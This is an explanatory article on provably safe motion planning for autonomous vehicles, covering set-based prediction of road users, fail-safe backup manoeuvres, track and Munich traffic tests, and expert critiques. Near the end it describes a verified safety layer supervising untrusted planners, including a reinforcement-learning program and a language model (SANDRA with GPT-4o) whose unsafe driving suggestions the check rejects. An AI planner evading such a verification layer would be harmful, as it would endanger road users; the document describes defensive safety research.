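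$$R \subseteq A \ \text{ and } \ R \subseteq B \quad \Longrightarrow \quad R \subseteq A \cap B$$

The same holds for any number of models. Althoff and Dolan already relied on this in 2014. It makes the method fast because each rough model is simple enough to solve with a formula. A single model with all the limits would have to switch equations whenever the car reached its top speed or came to a stop, and computing its reachable set takes too long in a moving car.

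The overlap is usually still larger than the true set. Reaching a particular spot may require swerving hard and accelerating fully at the same time. Each model permits one of these, but no tyre has the grip for both. To see how much this matters, Althoff and Magdici simulated a BMW 320i in detail, with separate loads and slip for all four wheels, and searched for extreme manoeuvres. In every half-second interval up to three seconds, the simulated car got close to the edges of the predicted region. The search took around ten hours, while the prediction took a fraction of a second. They tested only one car at one fork, starting at 10 m/s, so the result shows that the sets can be tight but is weaker evidence of how tight they usually are.

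### What a forgotten rule costs

Leaving out a limit means overlapping fewer sets, and the result can only get larger. The worked example shows how much larger.

| Limit left out | Region after 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| None | 12.1 to 49.0 m |
| Engine power | 12.1 to 49.5 m |
| Speed cap | 12.1 to 56.5 m |
| Engine power and speed cap | 12.1 to 77.7 m |
| Ban on reversing | 5.7 to 49.0 m |

In every row the car is still inside the region, so the proof still holds. For the same reason, SPOT needs no new proof when it drops a rule for a driver who has broken it.

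Althoff and Magdici point out that forecasts based on simulation lack this property. A program that samples a thousand possible futures will draw a different thousand after dropping a rule, and these may miss places that the first thousand covered.

The property protects only against omissions. A limit that is too tight makes the region too small, as happened in two versions of SPOT. The 2014 version measured progress along the centre line of the lane, but drivers can cut corners. In a right-angle bend in a lane 3.5 metres wide, the inner edge is 2.7 metres shorter than the centre line, so a car could be that far beyond the predicted region. Althoff and Magdici corrected this in 2016 but assumed that a car keeps its heading throughout the prediction, so a car that had turned sideways could stick out of its predicted region. Koschi and Althoff dropped that assumption in 2020. The proofs in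 the earlier papers didn't reveal either problem because both were in the assumptions.

### Turning circles, right of way and safe gaps

Three more steps remove ground that a car can't reach or may not enter. In one of them, SPOT removes a small circle on each side of the car, because a car can't drive into the area inside its tightest turn. With the default settings, this removes very little ground. The defaults allow for a wheelbase as short as 1.8 metres and a steering angle of 57 degrees, which gives a circle with a radius of about 25 centimetres for a car 1.8 metres wide. Uncertainty about the car's position and shape shrinks the circle further, often to nothing. Koschi and Althoff advise users to replace the defaults with values from their own country's regulations.

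Right-of-way rules can remove much more of the predicted area. The program uses the map to exclude areas that a road user may not enter at a given time, for instance because of a red light or because someone else has priority. At a simulated junction in Munich, this stops the program from predicting that an oncoming car will turn left across the ego vehicle's path.

In the third step, SPOT assumes that cars in neighbouring lanes will leave a safe gap if they move in front of the ego vehicle, as traffic law requires, and removes that gap from their predicted positions. Without this step, the ego vehicle would never have a clear road on a busy motorway, because any of those cars could physically swerve into the space just ahead of it. SPOT computes the gap from the two cars' speeds, their braking and the ego vehicle's reaction delay, much as in the car-following rule.

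Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 33 m/s, both cars can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction delay is 0.3 seconds, the value that Koschi and Althoff chose in 2017 for automated vehicles. A car that moves in ahead at 27 m/s then has to leave a gap of 32.4 metres, while one at 35 m/s has to leave only 1.4 metres because it is pulling away.

Overestimating this area is dangerous because the program subtracts it, so any error should make the area too small. A short reaction delay is therefore the cautious choice, since it shortens the gap the program assumes other drivers will leave. The 2020 default was one second, which at this speed lengthens the gap by more than 20 metres, so it relies considerably more on other drivers keeping their distance than the 2017 setting did.

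Drivers sometimes cut in too closely, especially in dense traffic. Once a car starts to move over, SPOT predicts it in its new lane, however small the gap. If the ego vehicle can't avoid a collision by then, Koschi and Althoff hold the other driver solely responsible. That is consistent with legal safety, but it doesn't protect the ego vehicle's passengers from the collision.

### Physical limits and legal ones

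These are the default limits in the 2020 version, and users can change any of them. Koschi and Althoff take the legal limits from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

| Limit | Motor vehicles | Cyclists | Pedestrians | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest acceleration or braking | 8.0 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | Physical |
| Top speed | 70 m/s | 12 m/s | 2.0 m/s | Physical, and an ISO standard |
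| Speed cap | 1.2 × speed limit | 1.2 × speed limit | – | Legal |
| Engine power reduces acceleration above | 7 m/s | no such limit | – | Physical |
| Reversing | forbidden | forbidden | – | Legal |
| Greatest steering angle, no turning round within the lane | 57° | 57° | – | Physical and legal |
| Changing lanes | same direction only | same direction only | – | Legal |
| Keeping to permitted ground | required | required | required | Legal |
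| Giving way | required | required | required | Legal |
| Safe gap to the ego vehicle | required | required | – | Legal |

Koschi (2021), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning*, predicts what he calls acceptable behaviour, meaning everything that is physically possible and that the traffic rules allow. This includes emergency braking, full acceleration and sudden lane changes, but not driving at 120 km/h through a town. A prediction with only physical limits would assume less and cover more, but Koschi explains that it would be useless on an ordinary road. Two cars could never pass each other on a two-lane road, because the oncoming one might always swerve across. If they would pass 1.5 metres apart, a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² would close that gap in 0.6 seconds. Koschi also rejects forecasting only the most likely behaviour,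 because the other driver may do something else.

On a two-lane road, the guarantee depends entirely on the assumption that oncoming drivers obey the law and stay on their side. The prediction does not cover a driver who falls asleep and drifts over the centre line until the program detects it, and head-on collisions are among the most severe car crashes. A planner that did not rely on this assumption probably could not use the road.

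Setting the physical limits also involves choices. Althoff and Magdici assumed that cars can brake and accelerate at up to 10 m/s², from a friction coefficient of 1.02. A year later, Koschi and Althoff used 8 m/s², from a coefficient of 0.82 for a good, dry road. The lower value alone reduces the radius of the disc after three seconds from 45 to 36 metres. Koopman and colleagues noted, in discussing the car-following rule, that some cars can probably brake at more than 1 g (about 9.8 m/s²).

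The pedestrians' top speed of 2 m/s is even less of a physical limit. It is the speed at which people change from walking to running, and it comes from an ISO standard on where to put guards around machinery. Koschi says that acceptable pedestrians "may walk but not run across the road". The default prediction therefore doesn't cover a child running after a ball, although running is physically ordinary. The program raises the limit only after it measures a higher speed, when the child is already running.

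### People on foot and on bicycles

In a car park or another open space, pedestrians can go anywhere, so only their maximum acceleration and speed constrain the prediction. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules*, by Koschi, Pek and colleagues, computes one region for each limit and takes the overlap. The limit on acceleration gives the same kind of disc as for a car. The limit on speed takes effect at the earliest moment the pedestrian could reach top speed, and from then on the region can spread by only 2 metres a second.

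With the 2020 defaults, someone walking at 1.4 m/s could reach top speed in 0.6 seconds. After three seconds, that person could be up to 5.8 metres ahead of the starting point, 0.3 metres behind it or about 4.4 metres to either side. A lane is narrower than 4.4 metres, so the area that each person on the pavement could reach would block the nearest lane.

Measurement errors also enlarge the region. Koschi and colleagues tested their method on recordings from a moving car, in which the uncertainty in a pedestrian's speed ranged from 0.21 to 1.5 m/s. After two seconds, the largest error moves the edge of the region outwards by 3 metres, while the acceleration limit they used at the time, 0.6 m/s², adds only 1.2 metres. Better sensors might therefore shrink the region for pedestrians more than a better model of walking would.

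On a street, the program adds rules about where pedestrians may be. They may use the pavement, and they may use a crossing when they have priority. Elsewhere the program assumes that they stay off the road, but it prepares for several ways in which they might not:

- Someone who steps onto the road carelessly stops as soon as possible, braking at 0.6 m/s². From 1.4 m/s this takes 1.6 metres.
- Someone who crosses anyway takes the shortest way, straight across, within a strip 2 metres wide.
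- Someone who walks along the road where there is no usable pavement stays within 1 metre of its edge.

The program decides which of these to allow by comparing the rules with what the person can physically do. If a pedestrian walks towards the kerb too fast to stop before it, no position satisfies both the rule and the acceleration limit. The program then drops the rule and predicts that the pedestrian will step onto the road, without having to guess their intentions.

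In one recorded case, when a pedestrian had just stepped off the kerb at 1.40 m/s, the program predicted only a short stopping area and the edge of the road. Half a second later, the pedestrian had taken one more step and was moving at 1.58 m/s, and the program predicted that they might cross the whole road. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in that time. Koschi and colleagues suggest that a separate system for recognising intentions could switch the rules off earlier, for example for a child playing beside the road. Switching them off never invalidates the proof, so even an unreliable recogniser would be safe to use for this.

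For cyclists, SPOT uses the vehicle model with a separate map layer, which can contain only cycle lanes or the rest of the road as well. The default limits allow a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s to reach 12 m/s in two seconds and be 29 metres ahead after three, almost twice as far as at a steady speed. Few cyclists could come close to this. Such generous limits leave the ego vehicle somewhat less room but help keep the safety proof valid, whereas the top speed assumed for pedestrians is too low.

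### Cars that block each other

So far, each prediction treats its road user as if nobody else were on the road. The predicted region for a fast car behind a slow lorry can then include places the car could reach only by driving through the lorry. Koschi and Althoff, in *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, remove these places. On a road with one lane in each direction, the car can never get ahead of the lorry, so the program cuts off the car's region one lorry length behind the furthest point the lorry could reach. It works through the queue from front to back.

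After a fork, the two vehicles may be on different branches, so the cut is valid only until the lorry could have reached the fork. Where lanes merge, the program can make the cut only once the order of the vehicles is certain.

The benefit of the cut depends strongly on the acceleration limit. In one simulated scene, the ego vehicle was planning to pass an obstacle in its lane while a truck at 8.3 m/s and a car at 28 m/s approached from the other direction. With a limit of 8 m/s², the cut removed little more than the length of the truck, because the truck could travel far in five seconds. With a limit of 2.5 m/s², as on snow, the cut was large enough to make the manoeuvre provably safe when it hadn't been before. The cut removes almost nothing on roads with several lanes in each direction, because cars can easily overtake each other there.

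The cut also relies on drivers obeying the rule against using the oncoming lane, which a driver stuck behind a slow truck has a strong motive to break. If the driver does break it, the program restores the missing region only after the car has begun to pull out. Koschi and Althoff recommend the cut as an optional refinement when there is computing time to spare, and they left it out of their 2020 experiments.

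### Fast enough to run in a car

The prediction is useful only if it finishes well before the events it predicts. The 2016 version took just under 0.2 seconds on a laptop-class processor to predict where one car could be over the next three seconds. The 2017 version took between 12 and 25 milliseconds per car. Both ran in MATLAB, which is slower than compiled code.

For the 2020 version, Koschi and Althoff rewrote the program in C++ and installed it in a BMW 7 series. In each planning cycle, the program took an average of 9.86 milliseconds to cover everyone in the scene for two seconds ahead, on a processor they had slowed to 1.2 GHz to save energy and limit heat. The time grows in proportion to the horizon, so predicting three seconds ahead would take about 15 milliseconds. It also grows in proportion to the number of road users, but the program can predict them in parallel.

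Koschi and Althoff describe the program as fast enough to replan 50 times a second, which allows 20 milliseconds per cycle. The average computation time was within this limit, but some cycles must have overrun, because the standard deviation was 12.02 milliseconds and times between 0 and 20 milliseconds with this mean can't have a standard deviation above about 10. They attribute most of the outliers to other software running on the same computer. A late prediction is harmless as long as the car still has an older plan that it has already checked.

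Using fewer, longer time intervals also reduces computing time, but it exaggerates the region. Althoff and Magdici recommend starting with intervals of half a second. If the ego vehicle's plan touches a predicted region, the program halves that interval and checks again to distinguish a real conflict from one caused by the coarse interval.

### Why the prediction can't look far ahead

Long predictions would not be useful even with more computing power, because the regions grow too quickly. The radius of the disc increases with the square of the prediction horizon. The speed cap and the ban on reversing slow this growth. In the worked example, the front limit moves forward at 16.67 m/s once the car could have reached the cap, while the rear limit stays where the car could have stopped.

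| Time ahead | Length of the disc | Length of lane after all limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m | 5.8 m |
| 2 s | 32 m | 20.3 m |
| 3 s | 72 m | 36.9 m |
| 5 s | 200 m | 70.3 m |
| 10 s | 800 m | 153.6 m |

At ten seconds ahead, the predicted region for one car covers more than 150 metres of its lane, plus the neighbouring lanes and any side roads on the way. In normal town traffic, the regions of a few such cars would cover every route. The regions grow this large because the prediction ignores what the driver will probably do. The same car could brake to a halt or accelerate to the speed cap, and the distance between those two possible positions grows every second.

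Althoff and Magdici therefore use two forecasts. An ordinary forecast of likely behaviour guides the long-term plan, including whether to overtake. They use the set-based prediction to check only the first part of that plan, together with a manoeuvre that would bring the car to safety from there. In their demonstration, the long-term plan covered five seconds and the set-based prediction covered half a second.

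The short horizon must still give the ego vehicle enough time to reach a safe state. A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds to stop from 50 km/h and 3.5 seconds from 100 km/h. Koschi and Althoff used a three-second horizon on roads with limits of up to 100 km/h, which was too short for a full stop at the higher speeds. In those cases, they required the plan to end at a safe distance from the other vehicles.

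## Keeping a proven backup manoeuvre ready at all times

A set-based prediction is useful for only a few seconds of a drive that can last for hours. To cover the whole drive, Pek and Althoff make sure that the ego vehicle always has a fail-safe trajectory, a backup that avoids every predicted occupancy and ends in a safe state. The vehicle may follow its ordinary plan while it can still switch to the backup. Before switching becomes impossible, it must either find a new backup or carry out the one it has.

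*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020, Nature Machine Intelligence) presents the method, and Pek's dissertation, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), gives the details. The software is a safety layer between the planner and the controller that steers and brakes. It needs the planner's trajectory, a map, and a list of surrounding road users with their measurement errors. It stores approved trajectories in memory, and the vehicle follows only these stored trajectories.

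### One planning cycle

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and a stationary car is 60 metres ahead in its lane. The planner proposes an intended trajectory that holds this speed for ten seconds, so the vehicle would hit the car after six seconds. The layer looks for the last moment at which the vehicle could still avoid the collision, rather than rejecting the whole plan.

If the brakes act after 0.3 seconds and deliver 4 m/s², stopping takes 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 metres. The vehicle can therefore follow the plan for 44.5 metres, or 4.45 seconds. Pek and Althoff call this the time-to-react. With $x(t)$ for the state that the plan reaches at time $t$, and $S(t)$ for the set of states that are invariably safe at that time, it is

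$$t_{TTR} = \sup\{\, t \in [0, t_h] \;:\; x(t) \in S(t) \,\}$$

The layer then computes a fail-safe trajectory that begins at the time-to-react. In the example, this trajectory brakes the vehicle to a stop just behind the stationary car. The first 4.45 seconds of the intended trajectory and the braking manoeuvre form one continuous plan. If the layer can verify this plan before the vehicle is due to start it, the layer stores it in the memory.

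Meanwhile, the planner keeps proposing new plans, one every 0.6 seconds in Pek's tests on recorded traffic. At that rate, it has about seven chances in the example to propose something better, such as a lane change, before the braking starts. When the car ahead is moving, the possibility that its driver brakes hard usually limits the time-to-react, so the layer has to keep renewing the backup as both cars move.

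Pek and Althoff start the backup manoeuvre as late as possible because designers usually want a safety system not to intervene until it is needed. The drawback is that the vehicle must then brake or swerve harder.

To find a fail-safe trajectory within milliseconds, they treat motion along the lane and motion across it as two separate optimisation problems. Both are convex, which means that a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. The program first checks whether braking alone is enough, since passengers tend to prefer it. If it isn't, the program calculates how hard the vehicle must accelerate sideways, $a_{eva}$, and leaves only the remaining grip for braking:

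$$a_{lon} = \sqrt{a_{max}^2 - a_{eva}^2}$$

With 8 m/s² of grip in total and a swerve that takes 4.8 m/s², 6.4 m/s² remains.

The solver accepts only linear constraints, but the safe following distance grows with the square of the speed. Pek and Althoff therefore approximate the curve of distance against speed with short straight lines that join points on it. Because the curve bends upwards, these lines never lie below it, so the approximation never underestimates the safe distance. With braking of 8 m/s² and a line for every 5 m/s of speed, it overestimates the distance by at most 0.4 metres.

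### Where a backup may end

An invariably safe state is one from which the vehicle can reach another invariably safe state without a collision. That definition is circular unless at least one state is safe for some other reason. In *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek and Althoff start with a vehicle at a standstill behind a stopped one, in a place where it is allowed to stand. It can stay in that state by not moving. They then work backwards in small time steps. A state is also safe if the vehicle can get from it to a state already known to be safe without a collision.

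Carrying this out exactly would take too long in a moving car, so Pek and Althoff use two formulas that find most of the safe states. One is the safe following distance. The other gives the distance at which the vehicle can still swerve into the next lane:

$$d_{eva} = v\left(\sqrt{\frac{2w}{a_{lat}}} + \delta\right) - s_b$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $w$ is how far it must move sideways, $a_{lat}$ is its sideways acceleration and $\delta$ is the steering delay. The last term, $s_b$, is the distance the vehicle in front covers while braking hard. The next lane must also have enough room.

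A fast vehicle can wait longer to swerve around an obstacle than to brake for it. For example, a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle might brake at 4 m/s² or move 3.5 metres sideways at 5 m/s², with a 0.3-second delay before either the steering or the brakes respond. At 13 m/s, it needs 19.3 metres to swerve and 25 metres to stop. At 6 m/s, stopping takes less distance, at 6.3 metres compared with 8.9 for swerving.

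The formula slightly underestimates the time needed. At the end of the calculated time, the vehicle has moved 3.5 metres but is still travelling sideways at almost 6 m/s and has yet to straighten up. The optimiser must find a complete manoeuvre that also stops the sideways motion and straightens the vehicle. If it can't, the layer doesn't approve the plan.

Leaving some safe states out of the set the planner uses rules out a few usable plans but does not make the vehicle less safe. Any error must make this set too small, whereas an error in predicting where other road users could be must make the predicted area too large.

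### The proof

The proof uses induction over planning cycles. In cycle $c$, the planner proposes an intended trajectory $I_c$, and the layer tries to find a fail-safe trajectory $F_c$ for it.

The vehicle starts at a standstill in a safe place, and its initial backup, $F_0$, is to stay there. The vehicle doesn't move until the layer verifies a proposal from the planner, and the verified motion already includes a safe ending.

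Now suppose the vehicle is carrying out a verified plan in some later cycle $c$. If the layer verifies the next proposal, the vehicle has a new safe plan. If it doesn't, the vehicle continues the old plan, including $F_c$, which takes it to a safe state. Either way, the vehicle is safe in cycle $c+1$, and the same argument applies to every cycle after that.

The induction depends on old backups staying valid. When the layer computed $F_c$, it predicted every place that an oncoming driver could reach by braking, accelerating or turning within the limits. Whichever of these the driver has since done, the oncoming car is inside the region that $F_c$ avoids. The layer therefore doesn't need to check the old plan against new measurements, even if these have become less precise.

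Earlier verification methods could reject a plan and leave the vehicle without another. Here, if a check fails, the vehicle continues with a plan that has already passed. The vehicle can return to normal driving partway through a fail-safe trajectory, as soon as the layer verifies a new proposal.

### What has to be true

The proof rests on several premises, and the consequences differ when one of them is false.

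| Premise | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Every road user's true position, speed and heading lie within the measured ranges | The prediction starts from the wrong place, and the road user may be outside it |
| The sensors detect everyone in view | The vehicle may plan a path straight through someone it has missed |
| The map is right | The prediction may leave out ground that others can use, such as a new side road |
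| Other road users respect the motion bounds | Someone may enter ground that the backup needs |
| The ego vehicle follows its plan | It may leave the ground that the layer checked |
| The computation finishes in time | The vehicle continues its old plan, which may mean braking for no good reason |

The measured ranges are a weak point. Pek derived them from the standard deviations of a Kalman filter, a common method for combining noisy measurements. If a range extends one standard deviation in each direction, a normally distributed error falls outside it almost a third of the time. Wider ranges would make this rarer but would also enlarge every predicted region.

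Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect an obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York, questioned this in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*, a collection of comments on the 2020 paper. The safety layer will probably share its sensors with the planner to save money, so both would make the same mistake, such as seeing two vehicles as one.

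Removing a rule from the predictions for a road user who has broken it only partly solves the problem. Pek concedes that the violation may already have made the stored backup manoeuvre unsafe, and there may be no time to find another.

The BMW that Pek used for testing strayed from its plan by up to 2.25 metres. It was 2.17 metres wide and the lanes were 3.5 metres wide, so a sideways error of that size would have put it well into the next lane. Pek and Althoff suggest enlarging the obstacles to allow for such errors, but their proof does not cover them. In a preliminary attempt to solve this, Pek took two of the backup manoeuvres the car had driven and replaced them with chains of one-second movements from a library of 16,000, each with a known maximum deviation. The replacement for a braking manoeuvre stayed clear of the obstacle, but the replacement for a swerve could have taken the car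 over the edge of the road.

A late result doesn't compromise safety as long as the layer discards it, as Pek's algorithm does. Measurement delays are more dangerous. If the data are 0.1 seconds old, a car travelling at 14 m/s has already moved 1.4 metres, and the prediction has to allow for that movement.

The program and the hardware must also work. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist at Swansea University, complained that the 2020 paper offered equations instead of an algorithm. The dissertation contains the algorithms, but Pek says the C++ and Python prototype could still behave unsafely, for instance because of a buffer overflow. Nobody had verified the code. Verifying it would be feasible because the layer has only a few thousand lines, but verifying a whole planner would be much harder. A fault that stops new plans from arriving is less serious, because the vehicle can still follow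 the plan in its memory.

### Two days on a test track

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 series on 13 and 14 August 2018, at a fenced BMW site near Maisach in Bavaria. The weather ranged from heavy rain to sunshine, and the speed limit was 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car, its sensors and its manoeuvres were real, and the physical obstacles were a foam car and a foam pedestrian. For safety, no other traffic was on the track. The computer simulated moving cars and added them to the sensor data. The foam pedestrian stood beside the lane, and the computer assigned it a speed.

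To show that the layer doesn't depend on a good planner, Pek and Althoff wrote a deliberately bad one. It chose random target speeds, weaved from side to side and ignored the foam car in its path. In one run, the planner accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s, and the layer then stopped it directly in front of the foam car. In a faster run, the layer steered the BMW into the next lane.

These are the six runs that Pek describes in detail:

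| Test | Time-to-react | Speed at that moment | Backup manoeuvre | Greatest sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam car in the lane | 7 s | about 10 m/s | Brake to a stop | – |
| Foam car in the lane | 11 s | 13.1 m/s | Swerve into the left lane | 4.4 m/s² |
| Simulated car cuts in, 54 m ahead at first | 2.75 s | 13.8 m/s | Brake hard | – |
| Simulated car cuts in, 45 m ahead at first | 3.25 s | 12.5 m/s | Swerve onto the shoulder | 4.1 m/s² |
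| Pedestrian steps into the lane and stops | 6 s | 12.2 m/s | Swerve round, return, stop | below 4.8 m/s² |
| Pedestrian keeps walking across | 6.5 s | 12.2 m/s | Swerve into the left lane | 4.8 m/s² |

In the two tests with a simulated car, Pek changed which lanes the BMW could use. When the shoulder was available, the BMW could start swerving onto it one time step (0.25 seconds) later than it could start braking, so the layer selected the swerve. Verification took 13 milliseconds in a test with the foam car, 26 in one with the simulated car and 23 in one with the pedestrian.

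The BMW avoided a collision in all 127 experiments. This is good evidence that a real car can carry out the backup manoeuvres and that its computer can find them quickly enough, even in the rain. It is much weaker evidence of how often the layer would fail on the road. The tests weren't a random sample of emergencies, since Pek timed the pedestrian to step into the lane at the time-to-react, so that the car would have to swerve. Even in a random sample, no failures in 127 tests would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%.

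The tests also couldn't show whether people keep to the motion bounds, because the only other moving cars were simulated. The prediction assumed that other cars accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s², but drivers can brake much harder than that.

### Recorded traffic in and around Munich

For their 2020 paper, Pek and colleagues drove the BMW in real traffic, recorded its sensor data, and later let the layer control a simulated vehicle in the same scenes. They chose three situations in which many urban accidents happen: a left turn, a lane change and a pedestrian crossing the road. The other road users' movements were replayed from the recordings, so they couldn't react to the simulated vehicle.

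In the left turn, the vehicle had to give way to oncoming cars and to a cyclist in a separate lane. Its plan passed the check at first but failed from 2.4 to 5.4 seconds, because the layer couldn't rule out that an oncoming car would reach the junction before the cyclist was out of the way. The backup manoeuvre slowed the vehicle and would have stopped it before the junction. As soon as the cyclist had passed, the layer verified the turn, and the vehicle completed it ahead of the oncoming cars.

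The lane change needed no intervention. When the vehicle began to move left, a car was approaching from behind in the left lane and might have sped up. The backup was to steer back to the right. In the next cycle, 0.6 seconds later, the layer found that the gap was still large enough for the vehicle to finish the lane change.

In the third scene, a man looking at his phone walked along the pavement and then suddenly crossed. The layer slowed the vehicle in time. But before he stepped onto the road, the researchers had switched off the rule that pedestrians stay off it, reasoning that a separate program could make this decision. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, doubts that a car's sensors could tell that someone is looking at a phone. The scene therefore shows what the layer does after a warning, but it doesn't test whether a car would get one.

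Pek and colleagues repeated the left turn and the pedestrian scene with two other planners, one of which ignored all other traffic. The choice of planner affected how smooth the ride was but hardly affected how long it took. With the planner that ignored traffic, the layer intervened more often and the vehicle braked at up to 6 m/s², but it still turned left safely after waiting at the junction for less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scene, the vehicle averaged 6.36 m/s with this planner, slightly more than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with the careful one.

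The paper concludes that the method can drastically reduce the number of accidents, but three recorded scenes can't establish that. Benjamin Heydecker, who studies transport at University College London, accepts the conclusion only if it compares vehicles that have the layer with the same vehicles without it.

### Is a stationary car safe?

The safety argument ends with the vehicle standing still or following another at a safe distance. Thimbleby objects that stationary cars are often not safe, for example on British motorways.

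A car that stops in a motorway lane risks being hit from behind. Suppose a driver approaches it at 120 km/h. With a reaction time of one second and braking of 8 m/s², the driver needs 103 metres to stop. In fog, or if the car is just beyond the brow of a hill, the driver may not see it from that far away. The proof covers this case only in the sense that the driver behind is to blame, because traffic law requires drivers to keep to a speed at which they can stop in time.

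Pek's method can forbid stopping in particular places, as it did inside the junction, but it allows stopping in an ordinary traffic lane. In the test with the pedestrian who kept walking, the BMW swerved into the left lane and stopped there. This was harmless on an empty track but could be dangerous on a German motorway, where the left lane is for overtaking.

A backup manoeuvre can also end in safe following, which is much better than stopping on a motorway as long as the vehicle in front keeps moving. Behind a stationary queue, the vehicle has to stop. A planner could try to reach the hard shoulder instead, but that may take longer than the period the prediction covers. Thimbleby's objection therefore does not refute the theorem, but it shows that legal safety is a much weaker standard than what passengers would call safe.

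### The driver behind

The planner also ignores vehicles behind the ego vehicle in the same lane, except when the ego vehicle changes lanes. As in the car-following rule, Pek and Althoff make the driver behind responsible for the gap.

Many drivers follow too closely, and starting the backup manoeuvre at the last possible moment makes this more dangerous. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 14 m/s with another car 10 metres behind it at the same speed. The ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after one second and then brakes equally hard. The cars collide just as the ego vehicle stops, with the car behind still moving at 8 m/s (29 km/h).

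If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the driver behind never gets closer than 6 metres. This gentler stop takes another 12.25 metres, so the ego vehicle would have to start braking 0.9 seconds sooner. Nothing in the method favours doing so, because its proof gives the same result either way. Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, similarly complains that the 2020 paper ignores how other drivers might react to the vehicle's manoeuvres.

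A planner could use the distance to the car behind to choose between verified backups, or to start one early. This would not change the proof and would probably prevent some injuries, but the vehicle would also brake more often when braking turns out to be unnecessary.

### A language model as the planner

The proof makes no assumption about where the intended trajectory comes from, so the layer can supervise software that nobody knows how to verify. Pek tested an early version of the idea with a program that had learned to change lanes by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Without the layer, the program crashed in nine of ten simulations, after 30 to 412 seconds. When it could choose only actions that the layer had verified, it caused no collisions.

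Spieker, Le Large and Lauer (2024), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, use a related design for planners that can't be trusted. Their program ranks several possible behaviours, checks them in order and carries out the first that passes. If none passes, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, which doesn't have to pass the check. The vehicle therefore always has an action available, but the stop could be dangerous, for example in the middle of a junction. In Pek and Althoff's method, by contrast, the backup has always passed its check before the vehicle needs it.

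*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses a language model to make driving decisions. A program describes the road and surrounding traffic in words, and the model returns three ranked suggestions, such as "decelerate" combined with "follow lane". The program translates each suggestion into a logical formula, then computes which states the ego vehicle could reach while obeying the formula and avoiding other road users. If at any point no such state remains, the suggestion fails. If all three fail, or the model doesn't respond in time, the vehicle falls back on a fail-safe plan.

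In one example, the vehicle was approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, and the user had asked it to drive faster. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, suggested three alternatives in order, which were accelerating into the right lane, moving into that lane at a steady speed, and slowing down in the current lane. Only slowing down passed the check. When the researchers added German traffic rules to the check, slowing down also failed because the vehicle was too close to the car in front. The fail-safe plan then brought the vehicle to a stop.

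Lin and colleagues check the suggestions by treating the ego vehicle as a point that can accelerate in any direction, which overestimates what it can do. If even this point has no way through, the suggestion is certainly unsafe, but if it has one, a real car may still be unable to follow it. Overestimating movement is cautious when predicting other road users, but for the ego vehicle it can let unsafe suggestions pass the check, so the guarantee has to come from the fail-safe plan.

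SANDRA and DiLu, two driving programs based on language models, each drove 30 six-second runs in each of three settings in a motorway simulator comparison.

| | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, dense traffic | Five lanes, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu: runs without a collision | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| SANDRA with only the most likely paths of others: runs without a collision | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
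| SANDRA with set-based prediction: runs without a collision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of fail-safe actions, without traffic rules | 3.8% | 7.4% | 7.9% |
| Share of fail-safe actions, with traffic rules | 25.9% | 26.9% | 25.8% |
| Distance travelled, without traffic rules | 113.6 m | 88.6 m | 86.4 m |
| Distance travelled, with traffic rules | 85.6 m | 70.1 m | 72.2 m |

SANDRA had some collisions without set-based prediction and none with it, although each version drove for only nine minutes in total. The simulator also had no emergency manoeuvres, so a harder version of its ordinary braking served as the backup instead of a verified manoeuvre.

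Adding three traffic rules (on safe distance, needless hard braking and speed limits) to the check raised the share of fail-safe actions to about a quarter. Lin and colleagues explain that most runs began with the vehicle too close to the one in front, so it was breaking the distance rule from the start and had to brake hard for the first few steps. The increase would probably be smaller on a longer drive that began with a safe gap. The paper also counts hard braking as justified whenever it is part of a fail-safe action. This lets the ego vehicle brake hard without breaking the rule, but it does not protect a driver close behind.

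GPT-4o took an average of 5.56 seconds to answer, while the safety check took 0.033 seconds. The simulated vehicle made a new decision every 0.2 seconds, so the simulation must have waited for the model. A real car at 14 m/s would travel 78 metres before each answer arrived. Qwen3, a smaller model running on a local computer, took 0.67 seconds. Checking all 12 combinations of actions without a language model was faster than using either model.

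## Four drives near Munich: how often the assumptions were broken

A safety layer can supervise any planner, but it relies on other road users staying within the motion bounds. Pek and Althoff couldn't check in their track tests whether people do. Four drives through ordinary traffic near Munich on the afternoon of 13 March 2019 provide better evidence. Koschi and Althoff used them to count how often people broke the assumed limits, and Pek and Althoff used them to count how often the safety layer would have taken over from the driver.

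### Recorded paths that stayed inside the sets

The TUM researchers had already tested their predictions on recordings. They predicted where a road user could go from a given moment in the recording onwards, then checked whether the recorded path stayed inside that region. Coverage is the share of cases in which it did.

Althoff and Magdici used a recording of the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles, where eight cameras on buildings had tracked the vehicles on a 600-metre stretch for 45 minutes one morning in June 2005. They repeatedly predicted two seconds ahead for 1,074 vehicles, and no vehicle left its predicted region.

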